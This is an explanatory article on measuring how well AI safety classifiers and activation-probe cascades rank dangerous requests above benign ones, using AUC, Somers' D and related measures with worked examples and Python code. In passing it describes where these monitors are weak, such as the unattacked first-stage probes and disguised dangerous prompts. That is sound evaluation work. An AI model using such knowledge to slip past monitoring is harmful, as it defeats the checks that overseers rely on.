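# Ranking metrics for classifiers that flag dangerous AI requests: AUC, Somers' D, ties, coarse scores and rare positives

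## What a safety classifier produces and what a ranking metric measures

A safety classifier is a model or rule for detecting dangerous prompts to an AI system or dangerous outputs from it. Companies that serve large language models use these classifiers to catch, for example, requests for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. They can then block the answer, show a warning or order a closer check. Many classifiers give each item a score, with a higher score meaning more danger. A ranking metric measures how well the scores put dangerous items above benign ones. The best known is the AUC, the chance that a random dangerous item scores higher than a random benign one, with a tie counting as one half. Somers' D gives the same information on a scale from −1 to 1. An evaluator can compute either metric before anyone sets the score at which the system acts.

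### Where classifiers sit

A classifier placed before the model reads the user's prompt. One placed after the model reads the answer, which can look harmless without the prompt. For that reason, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced Anthropic's older pair of classifiers, one for prompts and one for outputs alone, with a single "exchange classifier". It reads the prompt and then follows the response in batches of tokens (words or pieces of words) as the model writes them, with the prompt still in view. Mistral AI's *Shieldstral 1.0* (2026), a small model, can classify prompts, responses or pairs of the two. The evaluator has to label the same text the classifier reads, because a dangerous prompt can receive a benign response, such as a refusal.

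Running a second language model over all traffic takes a lot of extra computation. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate the increase at about 25% when Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, screens for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is why there is interest in activation probes, very small classifiers that read the activations, the internal numbers the guarded model already computes as it processes text. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

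Developers therefore use probes as the first stage of a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little compute scores every exchange and a larger one scores only those the first flags as suspicious. In Anthropic's system, the probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier. The final score of an escalated exchange is a weighted average of the two classifiers' raw scores, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the second stage. Because the first stage escalates exchanges instead of refusing them, the system can tolerate many more false alarms from it than from a classifier that acts alone.

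Cunningham, Peng and colleagues calculate total compute as the compute for the first stage plus *f* times the compute for the second, where *f* is the share of harmless items that the first stage passes on. If the first stage is a probe that uses 0.1% of the guarded model's compute (their illustrative figure), the second stage uses as much as the guarded model, and *f* is 5%, the total is 5.1% of the guarded model's compute. In their tests, the best first stages cut compute more than tenfold with no significant loss of performance. But they ran those tests on a fixed collection of prompts, and nobody had attacked the probes directly, which matters because a harmful prompt that the probe misses never reaches the stronger model.

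### What they return

A probe returns a number. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to catch cyber-offensive prompts to its Gemini models. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products for each token and averages these sums over the prompt. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. A classification head, the small last layer of a model built to classify texts, does much the same.

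Guard models that are themselves language models output words, but the developer can also read the probability of each word. The model card for Mistral AI's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* describes a typical method. The developer asks the model a yes/no question about the content, such as whether it promotes violence, and takes the model's internal values z_yes and z_no for "yes" and "no" as the first word of the reply. The score is exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)), and the example code flags anything above 0.5. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) uses the same formula with the words "unsafe" and "safe" and lets the operator change the threshold.

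Other classifiers return an ordered severity level. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, for example, sorts content into safe, controversial and unsafe. To compare it with two-way classifiers on Taiwanese prompts, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *TWGuard*, had to count "controversial" as either safe or unsafe, and they tested both. Counting it as unsafe tripled the false alarms.

A language model can also write a rating. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one to write a rationale and then a risk score from 0 to 100. The scale has five bands of 20 points each, for benign, low, moderate, high and extreme risk.

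The last kind of output is a bare verdict, a yes or no with no score that the evaluator can see. Kramár and colleagues got verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Flash by giving it a detection prompt and reading its decision from the reply, which left no threshold to adjust. Often, though, a classifier gives only a verdict because the evaluator's access is limited. Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, gives its verdict as "safe" or "unsafe", but Chu and colleagues got a usable score from it by reading the probability of that first word. An evaluator who receives only the text through an interface cannot do this.

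### Labels, thresholds and the four counts

To judge any of these classifiers, an evaluator needs a test set in which each item has a reference label, dangerous or benign. People usually assign the labels, and they can reasonably disagree. For example, Chu and colleagues note that a prompt about same-sex marriage may deserve different labels in Singapore and Taiwan. The evaluator then picks a threshold, and the system flags every item that scores at or above it. Each item then falls into one of the four cells of the confusion matrix.

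Chu and colleagues tested Llama-Guard-3-8B on 665 Taiwanese prompts, 20% of them unsafe. It wrongly flagged 14 safe prompts and missed 58 unsafe ones, which means it correctly flagged 75 unsafe prompts and correctly passed 518 safe ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 75 (true positives) | 58 (false negatives) | 133 |
| Benign | 14 (false positives) | 518 (true negatives) | 532 |
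| Total | 89 | 576 | 665 |

Four rates come out of this table:

- The true positive rate (TPR, or recall) is the share of dangerous items that the classifier flags: 75/133 = 0.564.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign items that it flags: 14/532 = 0.026.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are dangerous: 75/89 = 0.843.
- The base rate is the share of dangerous items in the whole set: 133/665 = 0.20.

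TPR and FPR are each calculated from one row of the table, so they don't depend on the mix of dangerous and benign items. Precision uses both rows, so it changes with the mix. Chu and colleagues drew their test from a larger pool of prompts, of which only 7.18% were unsafe. At that base rate, with the same TPR and FPR, precision would drop from 0.84 to about 0.62, though the classifier would be no worse.

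### Why judge the ranking before the threshold

TPR, FPR and precision all describe a classifier and a threshold together, so it can be hard to tell which of the two explains a result. In Kramár and colleagues' work on Gemini, a linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 99.13% of attacks on very long prompts and wrongly flagged 0.5% of benign traffic. A linear probe that takes the peak of a moving average missed 1.73% of attacks and wrongly flagged 13.55% of benign traffic. Both thresholds had been fixed on short prompts. These four numbers don't establish that the peak probe is better, because a single classifier could have produced both results with a strict threshold and then a lax one. There are still good reasons to expect the peak probe to do better on long prompts, since averaging over many tokens dilutes a short harmful passage. Telling the two explanations apart requires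 comparing how each probe orders the prompts.

Thresholds also change, often for reasons unrelated to the classifier, such as policy. Ding and colleagues point out that the platform X allows properly labelled adult content, while some communities on Reddit want posts fit for a general audience. FlexGuard uses the same model for strict, moderate and loose policies, with default thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 respectively.

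A change of policy may also change the labels. Under the loose policy in Ding and colleagues' benchmark, an item of moderate risk counts as safe, so the classifier has to rank high and extreme items above moderate ones. Qwen3Guard's F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, fell by 19.2% on prompts from the strict to the loose policy, even after the researchers had tuned a threshold for each. Some of that fall is probably due to the lower base rate of unsafe items. Half of the benchmark is benign and the other four levels share the rest equally, so the base rate drops from 50% under the strict policy to 25% under the loose one, and F1 falls with the base rate even when the ranking is just as good. Either way, the evaluator has to recompute the ranking metric with the new labels.

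Thresholds also depend on review capacity. If a team can read 200 flagged conversations a day, operators set the threshold to flag about 200 and lower it when the team grows. In a cascade, the limit is computing power. An earlier version of Anthropic's cascade sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage, while the later one sends 5.5%. Whatever share the second stage can handle, the first stage should rank the exchanges most in need of a second look highest. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. Prompts below the lower one pass, prompts above the upper one count as attacks, and a language model decides about those in between.

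The choice of threshold also depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds to minimise a weighted average of error rates, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. Another company that weighted them the other way round would get a different threshold from the same scores. The choice can make a large difference. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) estimated that a classifier built on BERT, an older language model, reliably covers 55% of the harmful material at the threshold with the largest gap between TPR and FPR, and 100% at a more cautious one.

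Researchers who test many classifiers at once rarely know any of this about the eventual users. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) default to a threshold of 0.5 for their fixed-threshold results and note that the base rate needed to tune it properly is often unknown. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), a study of probes for malicious inputs, recommends a threshold-free metric computed separately for each dataset.

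### What the ranking leaves out

Suppose a probe gives raw scores z to three dangerous prompts (D1 to D3) and four benign ones (B1 to B4). B1 might be a request to explain a famous data breach, which on the surface resembles an attack. The table shows the raw scores, those scores after a sigmoid, and the result when the developer triples each raw score before applying the sigmoid.

| Prompt | Label | z | σ(z) | σ(3z) |
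|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | dangerous | 3.0 | 0.953 | 0.9999 |
| D2 | dangerous | 1.0 | 0.731 | 0.953 |
| B1 | benign | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.818 |
| D3 | dangerous | −0.5 | 0.378 | 0.182 |
| B2 | benign | −1.0 | 0.269 | 0.047 |
| B3 | benign | −2.0 | 0.119 | 0.002 |
| B4 | benign | −3.0 | 0.047 | 0.0001 |

Pairing each of the three dangerous prompts with each of the four benign ones gives twelve pairs. In all three columns, the dangerous prompt has the higher score in every pair except D3 and B1, so the AUC is 11/12 in each column. Applying a strictly increasing function g to the scores never changes a metric that depends only on which of two scores is higher, such as AUC, because g(a) is greater than g(b) exactly when a is greater than b.

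When the scores are rescaled, the threshold has to be converted too. A threshold τ on σ(z) corresponds to ln(τ/(1 − τ)) on z, so 0.5 becomes 0. Kezins and colleagues use this conversion in their proofs. An operator who keeps the old threshold after a change of scale may flag different requests. For example, a threshold of 0.35 flags D3 in the σ(z) column but not in the σ(3z) column.

The two sigmoid columns also imply different probabilities of danger. A score is calibrated if it matches the frequency of danger, so that about 80% of all items with a score of 0.8 are dangerous. D2 gets 0.731 in one column and 0.953 in the other, and at most one of these can be the right probability for prompts like it. The ranking metric cannot show which, if either, is right. Mistral AI advertises Shieldstral's score as a "calibrated yes/no probability", but even a perfect AUC would not confirm that the score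 is calibrated.

Evaluators check calibration separately, often with the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and actual accuracy. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that guard models were overconfident, and that many confidently predicted danger when the input was only the word "unsafe". Better ranking doesn't guarantee better calibration. When Lek and colleagues compared their own LLaDA-Guard with a dozen other guards, Qwen3Guard had the best average score on a ranking measure built from precision and recall, 94.06 against 92.66 for LLaDA-Guard, but its calibration error was worse, 0.1384 against 0.0875. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scored higher than LLaDA-Guard on ranking, 89.79 to 84.52, but lower on F1 at the 0.5 threshold,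 68.87 to 77.55. A user might therefore prefer Qwen3Guard on ToxicChat, but only if they can choose another threshold.

Some changes that look like rescaling alter the order of the prompts. Chu and colleagues' score for Llama Guard is the probability of "unsafe" if the model writes that word, and one minus the probability of "safe" if it writes "safe". Shieldstral's recipe divides the probability of "unsafe" by the total for the two words. The two methods agree only when these words take up all the probability. Suppose the model gives 90% to "safe", 5% to "unsafe" and 5% to other words for one prompt, and 93%, 6% and 1% for another. The first method scores the prompts 0.10 and 0.07, and the second scores them 0.053 and 0.061, which reverses their order. A ranking metric for such a guard model therefore depends on the recipe as well as the model, and an evaluator should report both.

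## Computing the AUC from pairs of prompts

Suppose a safety classifier scores ten prompts, four dangerous and six benign. The dangerous prompts get 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30. The benign ones get 0.70, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. The benign prompt at 0.70 might be a student's question about how ransomware spreads, and the dangerous one at 0.30 might be a request for malware hidden inside a short story.

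To compute the AUC, the evaluator compares every dangerous prompt with every benign one, which makes 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. A pair is concordant if the dangerous prompt has the higher score, discordant if it has the lower score, and tied if the scores are equal. A concordant pair counts as 1, a discordant pair as 0, and a tied pair as one half, the average result of guessing. In the table, each row is a dangerous prompt and each column is a benign one.

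| | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.30** | 0 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **0.60** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **0.80** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **0.95** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

There are 20 concordant pairs, 3 discordant pairs and 1 tied pair, so the AUC is 20.5/24 = 0.854. Somers' D, which subtracts the discordant pairs from the concordant ones, is 17/24 = 0.708. Neither metric counts pairs of prompts with the same label, so the order of the two highest-scoring dangerous prompts doesn't affect the result.

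Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained this reading of the AUC to radiologists in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*. In their example, one reader rated CT images from 109 patients, 58 normal and 51 abnormal, on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". That gives 58 × 51 = 2,958 pairs. Under the same scoring rule, their points total 2,642, so the AUC is 2,642 / 2,958 = 0.893.

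Hanley and McNeil point out that the reader's separate ratings are enough to work out what the reader would have said about any pair of images, even though the reader never saw two side by side. They connect this to older perception experiments in which a person gets two stimuli, one containing a signal and one only noise, and has to pick out the signal. The area under the ROC curve equals the share of correct answers in that task. This holds for any distribution of scores, which is useful for safety classifiers because their scores often bunch up near 0 and 1 instead of following a bell curve.

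### Drawing the ROC curve

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold moves. The evaluator starts with a threshold above every score, so the classifier flags nothing, and lowers it one score at a time. Each newly flagged dangerous prompt moves the curve up by 1/4, and each newly flagged benign prompt moves it right by 1/6.

| Threshold | Newly flagged | TPR | FPR |
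|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.95 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | dangerous | 1/4 | 0 |
| 0.80 | dangerous | 2/4 | 0 |
| 0.70 | benign | 2/4 | 1/6 |
| 0.60 | dangerous | 3/4 | 1/6 |
| 0.40 | benign | 3/4 | 2/6 |
| 0.30 | one of each | 4/4 | 3/6 |
| 0.20 | benign | 4/4 | 4/6 |
| 0.10 | benign | 4/4 | 5/6 |
| 0.05 | benign | 4/4 | 6/6 |

At 0.30 the classifier starts to flag a dangerous and a benign prompt at the same time, so the curve moves diagonally.

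The same curve is visible in the table of pairs. It starts at the bottom left corner and goes up two cells, right one, up one, right one, diagonally across the cell with the ½, and then right to the edge. Every concordant pair lies below this path and every discordant pair above it, and the diagonal cuts the tied pair in half. If the table is a square with sides of length 1, each cell is 1/6 wide and 1/4 high, so its area is 1/24. From left to right, the columns contain 2, 3, 3½, 4, 4 and 4 cells below the path, which add up to 20½ cells, or an area of 0.854, the same number as before.

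Hand and Till (2001), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Area Under the ROC Curve*, give the general argument. In the terms used here, pick a benign prompt at random and put the threshold at its score. The TPR at that threshold is the chance that a random dangerous prompt scores higher. Averaging over all benign prompts gives the area under the curve, because each benign prompt takes up an equal share of the horizontal axis. With ties included,

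AUC = P(dangerous score > benign score) + ½ P(dangerous score = benign score).

The evaluator should use every distinct score as a threshold. If someone uses only 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 on the ten prompts and joins the points with straight lines, the area is 21.5/24 = 0.896, which is too high. The coarse grid treats all prompts between two neighbouring thresholds as tied, which here gives half a point each to two discordant pairs. However, Hand and Till warn that taking several points at a time usually makes the area too low, since in a decent classifier most of the pairs that become tied are concordant.

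Smoothing the curve also changes the area. For the CT ratings, Hanley and McNeil got 0.893 from the raw points, but 0.911 and 0.905 from two methods of fitting a smooth curve. An evaluator who smooths the curve should say so, because smoothing alone could produce a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between two classifiers.

### Ranks instead of pairs

The total of 20.5 points is also the Mann–Whitney U statistic, which statisticians use to test whether the values in one group tend to be higher than those in another. This test is also called the Wilcoxon rank-sum test. With *m* dangerous and *n* benign prompts, AUC = U/(*mn*).

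U has a formula that avoids pairs altogether. Rank all the prompts together from the lowest score to the highest, and give tied prompts the average of the ranks they occupy. If R is the sum of the ranks of the dangerous prompts, then

U = R − *m*(*m* + 1)/2.

In the example, the two prompts at 0.30 occupy ranks 4 and 5, so each gets 4.5. The dangerous prompts have ranks 4.5, 7, 9 and 10, which add up to 30.5. Subtracting 4 × 5/2 = 10 leaves 20.5.

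Hand and Till's derivation shows why the subtraction works. When the dangerous prompts are ordered from the lowest score to the highest, the rank of the *i*-th one is the number of prompts that score no higher than it, itself included. Exactly *i* of those are dangerous, so the rest are benign. For the four dangerous prompts this gives 4.5 − 1 = 3.5, 7 − 2 = 5, 9 − 3 = 6 and 10 − 4 = 6, which are the row totals in the table of pairs. Hand and Till assume there are no ties, but average ranks handle them by adding half a point for each tied pair.

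Some textbooks define U as the smaller of two values, one for each group, and using that definition can give the wrong AUC. The benign prompts have a rank sum of 24.5, so their value is 24.5 − 6 × 7/2 = 3.5. The two values always add up to *mn*, here 24. Dividing the smaller one by 24 gives 0.146, which makes a good classifier look worse than chance.

Ranking also saves a lot of work on large test sets. With 1,000 dangerous and 100,000 benign prompts there are 100 million pairs, while sorting 101,000 scores takes somewhere around 1.7 million comparisons. After sorting, the computer goes through the scores once from the bottom and keeps a running count of the benign prompts it has passed. This Python function does it:

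```python
from itertools import groupby

def auc(scores, labels):          # label 1 = dangerous, 0 = benign
    items = sorted(zip(scores, labels))
    below = points = 0
    for _, group in groupby(items, key=lambda item: item[0]):
        tied = [label for _, label in group]
        d = sum(tied)             # dangerous prompts at this score
        b = len(tied) - d         # benign prompts at this score
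        points += d * (below + b / 2)
        below += b
    return points / (below * sum(labels))
```

On the ten prompts, the function first counts three benign prompts, then adds 3.5 points at 0.30, 5 at 0.60, and 6 each at 0.80 and 0.95. It has to process all prompts with the same score together. The sort puts the benign prompt at 0.30 before the dangerous one, so processing them one by one would count that tie as a full point and give an AUC of 21/24 = 0.875.

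### Reading 1, 0.5 and values below 0.5

An AUC of 1 means that every dangerous prompt in the test set scores higher than every benign one. Some threshold then separates the two groups without error, although the operator may not be using that threshold.

Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and so does assigning the same score to every prompt. Informative scores can also give 0.5. Suppose half of the dangerous prompts score 0.9, the other half score 0.1, and all the benign ones score 0.5. The AUC is exactly 0.5, yet the scores identify every dangerous prompt. This could happen if a classifier gives blunt requests high scores but scores disguised ones lower than ordinary conversation. A histogram of the scores for each label would show the pattern.

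If the AUC is below 0.5, benign prompts tend to score higher than dangerous ones. Hand and Till note that inverting such a classifier's predictions would make it better than chance. With a safety classifier, though, it's worth first finding out why the ranking is backwards, because the most likely reason is a bug.

One common bug is a reversed score. If the developer reads off the probability of "safe" instead of "unsafe", each score *s* in the example becomes 1 − *s* and the AUC becomes 3.5/24 = 0.146. Swapping the labels, so that 1 stands for benign, gives the same 0.146. So does putting TPR and FPR on the wrong axes. The number alone can't tell these mistakes apart, and it can't tell them from a classifier that really does rank the prompts backwards. A few extra checks usually can:

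| Cause | A few obviously dangerous and harmless prompts | Same classifier, other test sets | Other classifiers, same test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed score | dangerous ones score lower | also below 0.5 | above 0.5 |
| Swapped labels | dangerous ones score higher | above 0.5 | also below 0.5 |
| Real reversal | dangerous ones usually score higher | usually above 0.5 | may go either way |

A real reversal, where the classifier tends to score harmless prompts above dangerous ones, is most plausible on a test set designed to be hard, with alarming words in the harmless prompts and polite language in the dangerous ones. Such a set can give several classifiers an AUC below 0.5 at once. Swapped labels would look the same, so the evaluator should check about twenty prompts against their labels. If there are only a handful of dangerous prompts, an AUC slightly below 0.5 may be due to chance.

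Two bugs can also cancel out in the AUC. If the evaluator reverses the score and also swaps the labels, the AUC returns to 0.854, but precision and recall now describe how well the classifier finds benign prompts. A good AUC therefore doesn't confirm that the evaluator coded the dangerous class as positive.

Reporting the larger of the AUC and 1 minus the AUC would hide all of these bugs. It would also make a useless classifier that got 0.48 by chance look slightly useful at 0.52. The evaluator should decide whether high or low scores mean danger before looking at the results.

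An AUC below 0.5 is sometimes desirable. Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) use AUCs in *Silent Alarm* to study what language models represent internally just before they answer. They compare 313 forbidden requests with harmless prompts that sound alarming. For each prompt, they count how many of the words most available to the model at that point belong to a certain group, such as words about refusal and risk. A high AUC for this group suggests that the model detects danger. For words about willingness to comply, an AUC below 0.5 is reassuring because it means that harmless prompts tend to have higher counts of these words than forbidden requests.

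### What the AUC averages over

The area under the ROC curve is the average TPR over all FPRs from 0 to 1, with equal weight on each. In the example, 0.5 of the total 0.854 comes from the right half of the curve, where the classifier flags at least half of all benign prompts. No company would run a filter that flags so many benign prompts, even as the first stage of a cascade.

The part of the curve that matters in practice can be very small. FPRs up to 1% take up one hundredth of the horizontal axis, so they can add at most 0.01 to the AUC. A classifier that catches no dangerous requests until its FPR reaches 1%, and all of them from there on, has an AUC of 0.99.

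Two classifiers with similar AUCs can therefore each do better at a different false-alarm limit. A second classifier might rank the same ten prompts with one benign prompt at the top, then all four dangerous ones, then the other five benign ones. It loses four pairs and wins twenty, so its AUC is 0.833, close to the first classifier's 0.854. If the operator accepts no false alarms, the first classifier catches two of the four dangerous prompts and the second catches none. With one false alarm, the first catches three and the second catches all four. The two ROC curves cross, and Hand and Till acknowledge that the AUC, as a global measure, does not reflect this.

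Hand and Till also show what the AUC implies about accuracy, the share of all items that a classifier gets right. Suppose an operator picks an item at random from the test set and uses its score as the threshold. If π₁ is the share of dangerous items and π₀ the share of benign ones, the expected accuracy is

½(π₁² + π₀²) + 2π₁π₀ × AUC.

For the ten prompts, that is ½(0.16 + 0.36) + 0.48 × 0.854 = 0.67, if an item exactly at the threshold counts as half right. Operators don't choose thresholds at random, but this result shows that the AUC summarizes performance over a whole range of thresholds, most of which nobody would pick.

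Akinrele and Gowda (2026) make a similar point in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* about detectors for prompt injection, attacks that insert instructions into the text a model reads. They evaluate detectors both on ranking and on allow/block decisions under a limit on false positives. They argue that even a modest FPR can make a safeguard unusable because most real traffic is benign. They found that no detector was best in all of their test settings. I take that as a reason to compute the AUC separately for each kind of attack and to look at the left end of the ROC curve, where the FPR is low.

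### How papers from 2026 report ranking

Recent papers on guard models use different ranking metrics. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), which describes a fast guardrail built on text embeddings, reports the AUC alongside accuracy, precision, recall and F1. It compares seven classifiers at a threshold of 0.25, chosen on validation data. The best one has an AUC of 0.990 and an F1 of 0.955 on test prompts that resemble the training data. A second classifier also has an AUC of 0.990, and the top five are all above 0.984, so the AUC hardly distinguishes them. An AUC of 0.990 also doesn't determine what share of dangerous prompts the classifier would catch at an FPR of 1%. *ExpGuard* (2026), a study of moderation in finance, medicine and law, reports this directly, as recall at FPRs of 1% and 5%.

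Chu et al. and Lek et al. both use the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) instead of the AUC. Chu et al. report that their fine-tuning on Taiwanese prompts raised Llama Guard's AUPRC from 0.654 to 0.970. Converting these figures into AUCs requires the individual scores, and precision depends on the base rate, so an AUPRC of 0.970 from one paper can't be meaningfully compared with an AUC of 0.990 from another.

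Both papers explain how they obtain the score for their own model. Chu and colleagues use the probability of the first word of the verdict. Lek and colleagues compare how well the text fits each of the two labels:

*s* = log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe).

LLaDA-Guard estimates the two probabilities by hiding parts of the text and measuring how well it can fill them in under each label. By default, it uses three randomly sampled masks per label. Repeating the test with different masks could therefore reverse the order of two prompts with nearly equal scores, and the AUC could change slightly even with the same model and prompts. Reproducing a ranking metric for such a guard requires the number of masks and the random seed as well as the formula.

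## Choosing between Somers' D and related concordance measures

Somers' D, Goodman and Kruskal's gamma and Kendall's tau all start with the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, which is 20 − 3 = 17 for the ten prompts scored earlier. Each measure divides this difference by a different number, so the same classifier gets a Somers' D of 0.71, a gamma of 0.74, a tau-b of 0.52 and a tau-a of 0.38. The c-index rescales Somers' D to run from 0 to 1, which gives 0.85.

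### Which pairs each measure counts

Kendall's tau, unlike the AUC, also counts pairs of prompts with the same label. With those included, the ten prompts form 10 × 9/2 = 45 pairs:

- 20 concordant pairs
- 3 discordant pairs
- 1 pair with different labels and the same score (the two prompts at 0.30)
- 21 pairs with the same label and different scores (6 dangerous pairs and 15 benign ones)

This means that 24 pairs differ in label, 44 differ in score and 23 differ in both.

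| Measure | Denominator | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somers' D | pairs with different labels | 17/24 | 0.708 |
| c-index | the same pairs, with half a point for a tied score | 20.5/24 | 0.854 |
| Gamma | pairs with different labels and different scores | 17/23 | 0.739 |
| Tau-a | all pairs | 17/45 | 0.378 |
| Tau-b | geometric mean of the pairs with different labels and the pairs with different scores | 17/√(24 × 44) | 0.523 |

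Robert H. Somers proposed D in 1962 in *A New Asymmetric Measure of Association for Ordinal Variables*. In the example, D is the chance that a random dangerous prompt scores higher than a random benign one (20/24) minus the chance that it scores lower (3/24). The tied pair stays in the denominator and adds nothing to either chance. This is why D and the AUC contain the same information. If P, Q and T are the numbers of concordant, discordant and tied pairs, and N is their sum, then

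2 × AUC − 1 = 2(P + T/2)/N − 1 = (2P + T − N)/N = (P − Q)/N = D.

For the ten prompts, 2 × 0.854 − 1 = 0.708.

The c-index, or Harrell's C, comes from medical statistics, where researchers use it to test predictions of how long patients will survive. Newson's *On the central role of Somers' D* lists both the AUC and the c-index as special cases of Somers' D. The c-index equals (D + 1)/2 for two or more ordered labels. With two labels it is the same as the AUC, but the plain AUC does not apply to more than two.

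Gamma leaves out the tied pair, so it is always at least as far from zero as D. One tie makes little difference here, but a classifier that returns only a few different scores can produce thousands of ties, and gamma then overstates how well it ranks dangerous requests above safe ones.

Tau-a divides by all 45 pairs. The 21 pairs with the same label can't be concordant or discordant, so even a perfect classifier could only reach 24/45 = 0.533 on these prompts. This makes tau-a a strange choice for judging scores against labels, but it suits comparisons between two sets of scores when neither is the reference. Newson (2002), in *Parameters behind “nonparametric” statistics*, gives the example of two lecturers who mark the same exam scripts. If tau-a between their marks is 0.7, then for two random scripts, the lecturers are 70 percentage points more likely to agree than to disagree on which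 is better. An evaluator could reasonably use tau in the same way to check whether two safety classifiers put the same prompts in roughly the same order.

### The two versions of Somers' D

Unlike tau, Somers' D is asymmetric. Dividing 17 by the 24 pairs with different labels gives 0.708, while dividing it by the 44 pairs with different scores gives 0.386. Both are correct values of Somers' D, but only the first equals 2 × AUC − 1. Tau-b is their geometric mean, √(0.708 × 0.386) = 0.523.

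Newson defines D with the help of tau-a:

D(Y given X) = tau-a(X, Y) / tau-a(X, X).

The denominator of Somers' D is the tau-a of X with itself, which is the chance that two random items differ on X. If X is the label, this chance is 24/45, and D is (17/45)/(24/45) = 17/24. If X is the score, the chance is 44/45, and D is 17/44.

The terminology makes it easy to pick the wrong version of Somers' D. In statistical software, X is the independent variable and Y is the dependent variable. An evaluator naturally thinks of the score as a predictor of the label and may enter it as the independent variable, which gives 0.386. The version that matches the AUC uses the label as the independent variable, which makes sense if the question is how scores differ between dangerous and benign prompts.

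Packages also differ in the order of their arguments. In SciPy, a Python library, `somersd(x, y)` treats the first input as the independent variable, so the labels go first. The R package DescTools, whose reference page is titled *Somers' Delta*, has a `direction` argument instead. According to University of Virginia Library's *Understanding Somers' D*, this argument specifies where the dependent variable is, and its default is "row". The first input forms the rows, so by default the first input is the dependent variable, the opposite of what SciPy does. Going by the documentation, the results for the ten prompts are:

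| Language | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Python | `somersd(labels, scores)` | 0.708 |
| Python | `somersd(scores, labels)` | 0.386 |
| R | `SomersDelta(labels, scores)` | 0.386 |
| R | `SomersDelta(labels, scores, direction = "column")` | 0.708 |

A test with three prompts, labelled 0, 0, 1 and scored 1, 2, 3, shows which version of Somers' D the function computes. The ranking is perfect, so the version that matches the AUC returns 1. The other version returns 2/3, because it also counts the pair of benign prompts in its denominator. The original paper doesn't settle the question, because SciPy's documentation warns that Somers arranged his rows and columns the other way round.

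Evaluators with only two labels can avoid the problem by computing the AUC from ranks and converting it to Somers' D. In R, they can also use `somers2` from the Hmisc package. RDocumentation describes it as fast on large samples but limited to a binary second variable, so it can't handle graded labels.

### How the class mix changes tau

Suppose the evaluator replaces each benign prompt in the example with ten identical copies. The test set now has 4 dangerous and 60 benign prompts. The chance that a random dangerous prompt outscores a random benign one stays the same. Of the 240 pairs with different labels, 200 are now concordant, 30 are discordant and 10 are tied.

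| Measure | 6 benign prompts | 60 benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Somers' D, pairs with different labels | 0.708 | 0.708 |
| Gamma | 0.739 | 0.739 |
| Tau-a | 0.378 | 0.084 |
| Tau-b | 0.523 | 0.263 |
| Somers' D, pairs with different scores | 0.386 | 0.098 |

The last three measures fall because their denominators include pairs of benign prompts, of which there are now 1,770. Tau-b falls less than it otherwise would because the ten copies of each benign prompt have equal scores, which removes 270 pairs from its denominator. If the benign prompts all had slightly different scores instead, tau-b would fall to about 0.24.

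When every prompt in a large test set has a different score, a perfect classifier has a tau-b of only about √(2*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the base rate. This maximum is 0.71 at a base rate of 50% and 0.045 at 0.1%. A tau-b of 0.04 could therefore describe an excellent classifier tested on realistic traffic or a nearly useless one tested on a balanced set.

Tau-b can also rise when a developer discards information. If the classifier in the example only returned a yes or no at a threshold of 0.60, it would flag three of the four dangerous prompts and one of the six benign ones. Somers' D would fall from 0.708 to 14/24 = 0.583, as it should, since the verdict no longer separates a prompt at 0.95 from one at 0.60. But tau-b would rise from 0.523 to 0.583, because its denominator no longer includes pairs that now share a verdict. These are good reasons to prefer Somers' D or the AUC to either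 tau when judging a score against dangerous and benign labels.

### Testing for a shortcut

The denominator of D depends only on the labels, so an evaluator can compare a classifier's D with the D of any other variable measured on the same prompts. The evaluator can therefore test the common worry that a classifier ranks prompts well only because it has picked up on a superficial feature, such as prompt length. In a test set full of elaborate jailbreaks, for instance, long prompts might be more likely to be dangerous.

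Newson proves that if two variables are associated only because both rise with a third, the third is at least as strongly associated with each of them as they are with each other. So if length explained the whole association between the score and the label, length would have a D at least as high as the classifier's.

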